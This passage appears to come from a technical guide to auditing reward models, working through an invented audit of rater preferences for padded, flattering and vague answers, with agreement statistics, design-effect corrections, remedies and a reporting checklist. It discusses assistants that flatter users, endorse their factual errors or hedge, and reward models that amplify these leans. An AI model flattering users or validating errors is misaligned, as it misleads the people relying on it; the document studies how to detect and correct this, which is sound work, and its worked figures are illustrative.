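| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

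Instructions to flatter did not detectably raise approval, but instructions to put accuracy first lowered it. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate differences. The accurate version was also told to hold its position when challenged, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its accuracy. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted from AI, but that doesn't show what they would choose if the truth came with less warmth.

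### Judgements after the facts and after a delay

An auditor can test whether raters would stand by their choices after learning the facts. Suppose 60% choose an answer that endorses a user's factual error. The auditor gives a random half of the raters a short explanation of the facts, then asks everyone to judge the pair again. If the endorsing answer's share falls to 25% among those who read the explanation and 58% among the rest, most of the original preference came from not knowing the facts. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people sometimes preferred a well-written error to the truth, which makes this explanation plausible. If the share stays near 55% in both groups, raters are knowingly choosing support over correction.

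Personal advice often involves no fact that the auditor could reveal, so it is more useful to ask people again after a delay. The auditor could randomly assign people with a real problem to receive either an affirming or a balanced reply, then ask them a month later what they did and whether the advice helped. The auditor could also show them both replies again, without saying which one they received, to test whether they still prefer the same one after seeing the consequences. When the problem is a conflict, the auditor should also ask the people on the other side, if they agree to take part.

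Asking people in advance how they want an assistant to behave is cheaper but less reliable. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written two years earlier still applied. But Kirk and colleagues showed them those statements before asking, and Wu's experiment with swapped choices suggests that people readily defend whatever they believe they said. A stricter test would let users choose whether the assistant should point out their mistakes over the next month, and switch at any time. If people chose corrections and kept them on while still clicking on flattering answers, the developer would have good reason to give the clicks less weight.

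None of these tests can settle the whole dispute. A user might prefer flattery knowing its effects and still act on it in a quarrel with someone else. *From Constitutions to Control* acknowledges that neither preference data nor a written constitution determines whose values a model should follow. A developer could reasonably let users choose a warm tone, refuse to reward factual errors, however popular, and require stronger evidence before training a model to take sides in personal conflicts.

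## One audit worked through from labels to remedy

In this invented example, a developer suspects that its reward model favours padded, flattering and vague answers, and hires an auditor to find out why. The auditor makes 100 controlled pairs for each feature and recruits 200 raters. Each rater judges five randomly assigned pairs per feature, then judges the same pairs again two weeks later, with the answers in a new random order. Ten raters see each pair, so each feature gets 1,000 judgements, each made twice, for a total of 2,000 labels. The auditor also rescales the reward model's scores to fit votes on ordinary pairs, then converts the scores into probabilities.

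| | Verbosity | Flattery | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the answer with the feature | 52% | 65% | 50% |
| Repeat agreement | 0.82 | 0.545 | 0.50 |
| Between-rater agreement | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.50 |
| Reward model's mean predicted probability | 78% | 66% | 70% |
| Variance between raters | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model minus raters | +26 points | +1 point | +20 points |

The variance is half the difference between the two agreement figures.

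### Three diagnoses

For verbosity, raters split almost evenly, but each rater is consistent. Two camps would produce these figures. Suppose 52.5% of raters choose the padded answer 90% of the time and 47.5% choose it 10% of the time. The padded answer then wins 52% of votes (0.525 × 0.9 + 0.475 × 0.1). Repeat agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in both camps, and between-rater agreement is 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.50. The variance across raters is 0.525 × 0.475 × 0.8² = 0.16, which matches the table.

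Other populations would give the same human figures for verbosity, such as one in which 34% of raters always chose the padded answer, 30% always chose the concise one and 36% tossed a coin. The auditor can tell this population from the two camps by counting how many of each rater's ten labels favour padding. With two camps, only about 3 of the 200 raters would have a count from four to six, compared with about 47 if some raters tossed a coin. Suppose the auditor finds 4 such raters. This supports the two-camp explanation.

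The reward model predicts that raters will choose the padded answer 78% of the time, but they chose it 52% of the time. Neither population explains the 26-point difference, which is bias the model added.

The flattery figures are what raters would produce if each chose the flattering answer 65% of the time on every pair, since two raters would then agree 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545). Raters share this weak lean, and the reward model has learned it accurately. Raters with no preference who click on the friendlier answer by default would give the same figures, so the auditor should also show some of these pairs with a tie button.

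For hedging, raters agree with themselves and with one another half the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The auditor finds no preference among raters, and the reward model has added a 20-point lean. Raters who didn't read the answers would also produce these figures. Their consistency on verbosity doesn't rule this out, because they can judge length without reading. A few pairs in which the vague answer omits the one fact the user asked for would show whether raters were reading.

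### How precise the figures are

If all 2,000 labels for a feature were independent, the standard error of each human percentage would be about 1.1 points. This is roughly right for flattery and hedging, but too small for verbosity, because ten labels from someone who loves padding carry little more information than one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual correction, the design effect, which is the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance:

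design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here B is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the share of total variance that lies between raters. For verbosity, ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so the design effect is 1 + 0.64 × 9 = 6.8. The 2,000 labels are worth about 300 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 2.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 58%, so the auditor can't tell which camp is larger.

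Statistical software can make this correction by grouping the labels by rater. *CoArena* (2026), a live comparison of AI agents, groups its votes by judge for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that confidence intervals that ignore such groups are likely to be too narrow.

The reward model's average also has sampling error, because it comes from only 100 pairs. If its probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs, the standard error is 2 points. The model's excess is then 26 ± 7 points for verbosity, 20 ± 5 for hedging and 1 ± 5 for flattery, so it could slightly exaggerate the preference for flattery.

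The difference between the two agreement figures has a standard error of about 0.015. For flattery and hedging, the auditor can't rule out a true difference of 0.03, which would mean raters' individual probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 12 points. Comparing raters' overall rates uses all ten labels and would usually detect a standard deviation of about 7 points.

All of these errors are calculated as if the raters were independent of one another. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels, so it is safer to recruit from several vendors than to rely on one.

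### The same audit without repeats

Without the second round, verbosity and hedging look almost the same. Raters choose the more verbose response 52% of the time and the more hedged one 50% of the time. For each feature, two raters agree on half of the pairs, and the reward model leans heavily towards the feature. An auditor would probably conclude that raters don't care about either. The developer would then correct the reward model for both and see no reason to let users choose how long responses should be.

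Rater identifiers would recover part of the loss. If raters were split into two camps, about 92% of them would choose the same kind of answer in at least four of their five first-round pairs, compared with 38% if they chose at random. Checking whether the preference lasts would still require a later round.

A real study, the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, found the opposite gap. When the language model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9%, while automatic evaluators favoured personalised answers substantially more often. The participants' near-even split resembles hedging, but the 68% repeat agreement reported earlier suggests that many of them did have preferences. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so no two people saw the same pair and agreement between raters can't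 be measured. The split could come from people who want different amounts of personalisation or from questions that call for different amounts.

### A remedy for each feature

**Verbosity** needs two changes. The reward model's predicted 78% preference for padded answers corresponds to a score gap of 1.27 points, while the raters' actual 52% corresponds to 0.08, so the model scores padded answers about 1.2 points too high. If the language model pads half of its answers before reinforcement learning, training at β = 2 would raise that share to 93% with the current scores and to 54% with corrected ones.

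To correct the scores, the developer can add new controlled pairs to the training data and label them with raters' individual votes, so that the padded answer wins about 52% of the time. It is also worth mixing in ordinary comparisons, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with Chatbot Arena data, to limit side effects from the artificial pairs.

Even a corrected model would give each group of annotators the length it wants only about half the time. A length setting solves this, but the auditor should first test pairs in which the longer answer adds useful detail, because the people who chose padding may want detail instead.

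**Flattery** requires the developer to decide whether to follow the labels, because a more accurate reward model would hardly change the outcome. If 20% of the language model's answers are flattering at the start, training at β = 2 raises that share to 49% with the present reward model and to 46% with one that matches raters exactly. If the developer decides not to follow the labels, subtracting about 0.66 points from the reward for flattering answers would keep the share at 20%. To detect agreement with false beliefs during training, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language-model judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activations.

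They also think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with written rules or supervision by models. The developer should test any replacement on the same controlled pairs, since language-model judges can favour flattery more than people do.

If the developer responded to the low repeat agreement on flattery by keeping only the labels that raters gave twice, the lean toward flattery would get stronger. Raters choose the flattering answer both times in 42% of cases (0.65²) and the plain answer both times in 12% (0.35²), so the flattering answer's share of the labels would rise from 65% to 78%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on.

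**Hedging** is simpler, because the raters don't share the reward model's bias toward vague answers. At β = 2, that bias would raise the share of vague answers from 30% to 70%. The developer can add controlled pairs in which the vague answer wins half the time, so that the reward model learns to ignore the difference. Pairs with honest statements of doubt don't belong in this set, because many reward models already penalise such statements too heavily.

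Bharadwaj and colleagues also corrected several biases in one round of training, and found improvements on length, jargon and vagueness with no loss of general quality. The auditor should still remeasure all three features on new pairs after training.

### The same number of labels from more or fewer raters

Suppose the auditor collects the same 2,000 labels on verbosity from a different number of people.

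| Raters | Pairs per rater | Standard error of the 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 50 | 9.0 points |

With 1,000 raters, the win rate is more precise and the agreement figures stay at 0.82 and 0.50. But each rater judges only one pair, so the auditor can't tell whether a person who wants padding on one prompt wants it on others. The auditor can therefore conclude that raters persistently disagree about individual pairs, but not that they form two camps. If tastes vary by prompt, a single length setting won't help much, and the language model would do better to ask users what length they want. Bharadwaj and colleagues were close to this situation, since their online participants could give at most three judgements per feature.

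With 20 raters, the auditor can tell what each person prefers but not how large each camp is. About one such panel in eleven would include at least 14 people from the camp that likes padding. The padded answer would then win about 66% of votes or more, and the auditor would report a shared preference for length.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that significance tests that follow each rater across items give higher p-values and need more raters. On DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters for one measure rose from 40 to 100.

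### Raters who remember their answers

Now suppose raters remember and copy their first choice on 17% of the repeated pairs. The figure comes from *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020), which repeated a survey question after about 20 minutes. Of the respondents, 60% could reproduce their earlier answer, and an estimated 17% did so from memory. Neither longer gaps within the survey nor a task meant to interfere with memory reduced the effect. Comparing two chatbot answers is a different task, so the rate for preference labels could be higher or lower.

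For flattery, repeat agreement would rise from 0.545 to 0.62 (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.545). The auditor would calculate a variance of 0.04 and report that some raters like flattery much more than others. The developer might then personalise something that nobody disagrees about. Hedging would also seem to divide raters.

The diagnosis for verbosity is safer, because raters with no stable differences would have to copy 64% of their first choices to raise repeat agreement from 0.50 to 0.82.

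The auditor can check for this problem by running the shuffling test on first-round labels alone, since remembering one pair can't make a rater consistent across different pairs. A longer gap between rounds also helps. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) found that after four months most people couldn't recall their answers, though they were more likely to remember extreme ones.

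### A rewrite that also changes quality

A language model has to supply details to turn a vague answer back into a specific one, and some of those details may be wrong. Suppose a third of the hedging pairs are flawed in this way. Raters choose the vague answer 70% of the time in the flawed pairs and 40% of the time in the sound ones, or 50% overall. The reward model predicts 74% for the flawed pairs and 68% for the sound ones, or 70% overall.

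The averages match the original audit, but the diagnosis is different. Raters mildly dislike vagueness when the facts are right, and the reward model's excess on sound pairs is 28 points instead of 20. The developer should aim for a predicted probability of 40%, so training the reward model to give vagueness no weight would remove only part of the bias.

The problem shows up in the agreement figures, which both rise to 0.54. An even split on every pair would give 0.50, and agreement is higher on pairs where most raters favour the same answer. The auditor should then read the pairs with lopsided votes to find out whether the rewrites are faulty or some prompts really suit a vague answer.

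The double rewrite doesn't cancel an error that occurs in only one direction. Reber and colleagues describe another check, comparing the reward model's scores for the original answers with its scores for the same answers after two rewrites. If the scores shift, the rewriting has changed something besides the feature.

### Signs, diagnoses and remedies

More than one row can apply to the same feature, as with verbosity in the audit.

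| Sign | Likely diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement is well above between-rater agreement, even after a long gap | Stable rater difference | Let users choose |
| The same, but the difference shrinks when the prompt is clearer | Underspecified prompt | Clarify the prompts, and train the model to ask when it matters |
| The two figures are equal, and votes favour the feature on most pairs | Shared rater bias | Decide openly whether to follow it |
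| Both figures are near 0.50 | Unstable responses or no preference | Add a tie option, and don't teach the model a lean |
| The two figures are equal but higher than the overall win rate implies | Preference that varies by prompt, or faulty rewrites | Read the pairs, then measure each type of prompt separately |
| The reward model's mean probability is above the share of votes | Model-added bias | Correct only the excess |

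### What an audit report should state

Medical researchers have a checklist for studies of agreement, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, applied it to a study of how pathologists read biopsies. They recommended adding a description of the population the cases came from and an explanation of how the researchers defined the correct diagnosis. They also warned that doctors may answer differently when they know they are being tested. An auditor can reduce this risk by mixing controlled pairs into ordinary labelling work.

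Adapted to preference labels, the checklist suggests that an audit report should give:

- the version of the reward model, and how the auditor converted its scores into probabilities
- the source of the prompts and answers, the rewriting instructions, and the share of rewrites that failed a human check
- who the raters were, who employed them and what instructions they received
- the planned and actual numbers of raters, pairs and repeats, and the time between rounds
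- the win rate, both agreement figures and the reward model's mean probability for each feature and type of prompt, with standard errors that group labels by rater
- the individual votes, with coded rater identifiers where privacy allows
- the smallest difference between raters that the audit could have detected, and the explanations it couldn't rule out
- the standard for a good answer, whether raters' votes, factual correctness or a written policy
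- which leans the developer chose to follow or reject, who made each decision and why
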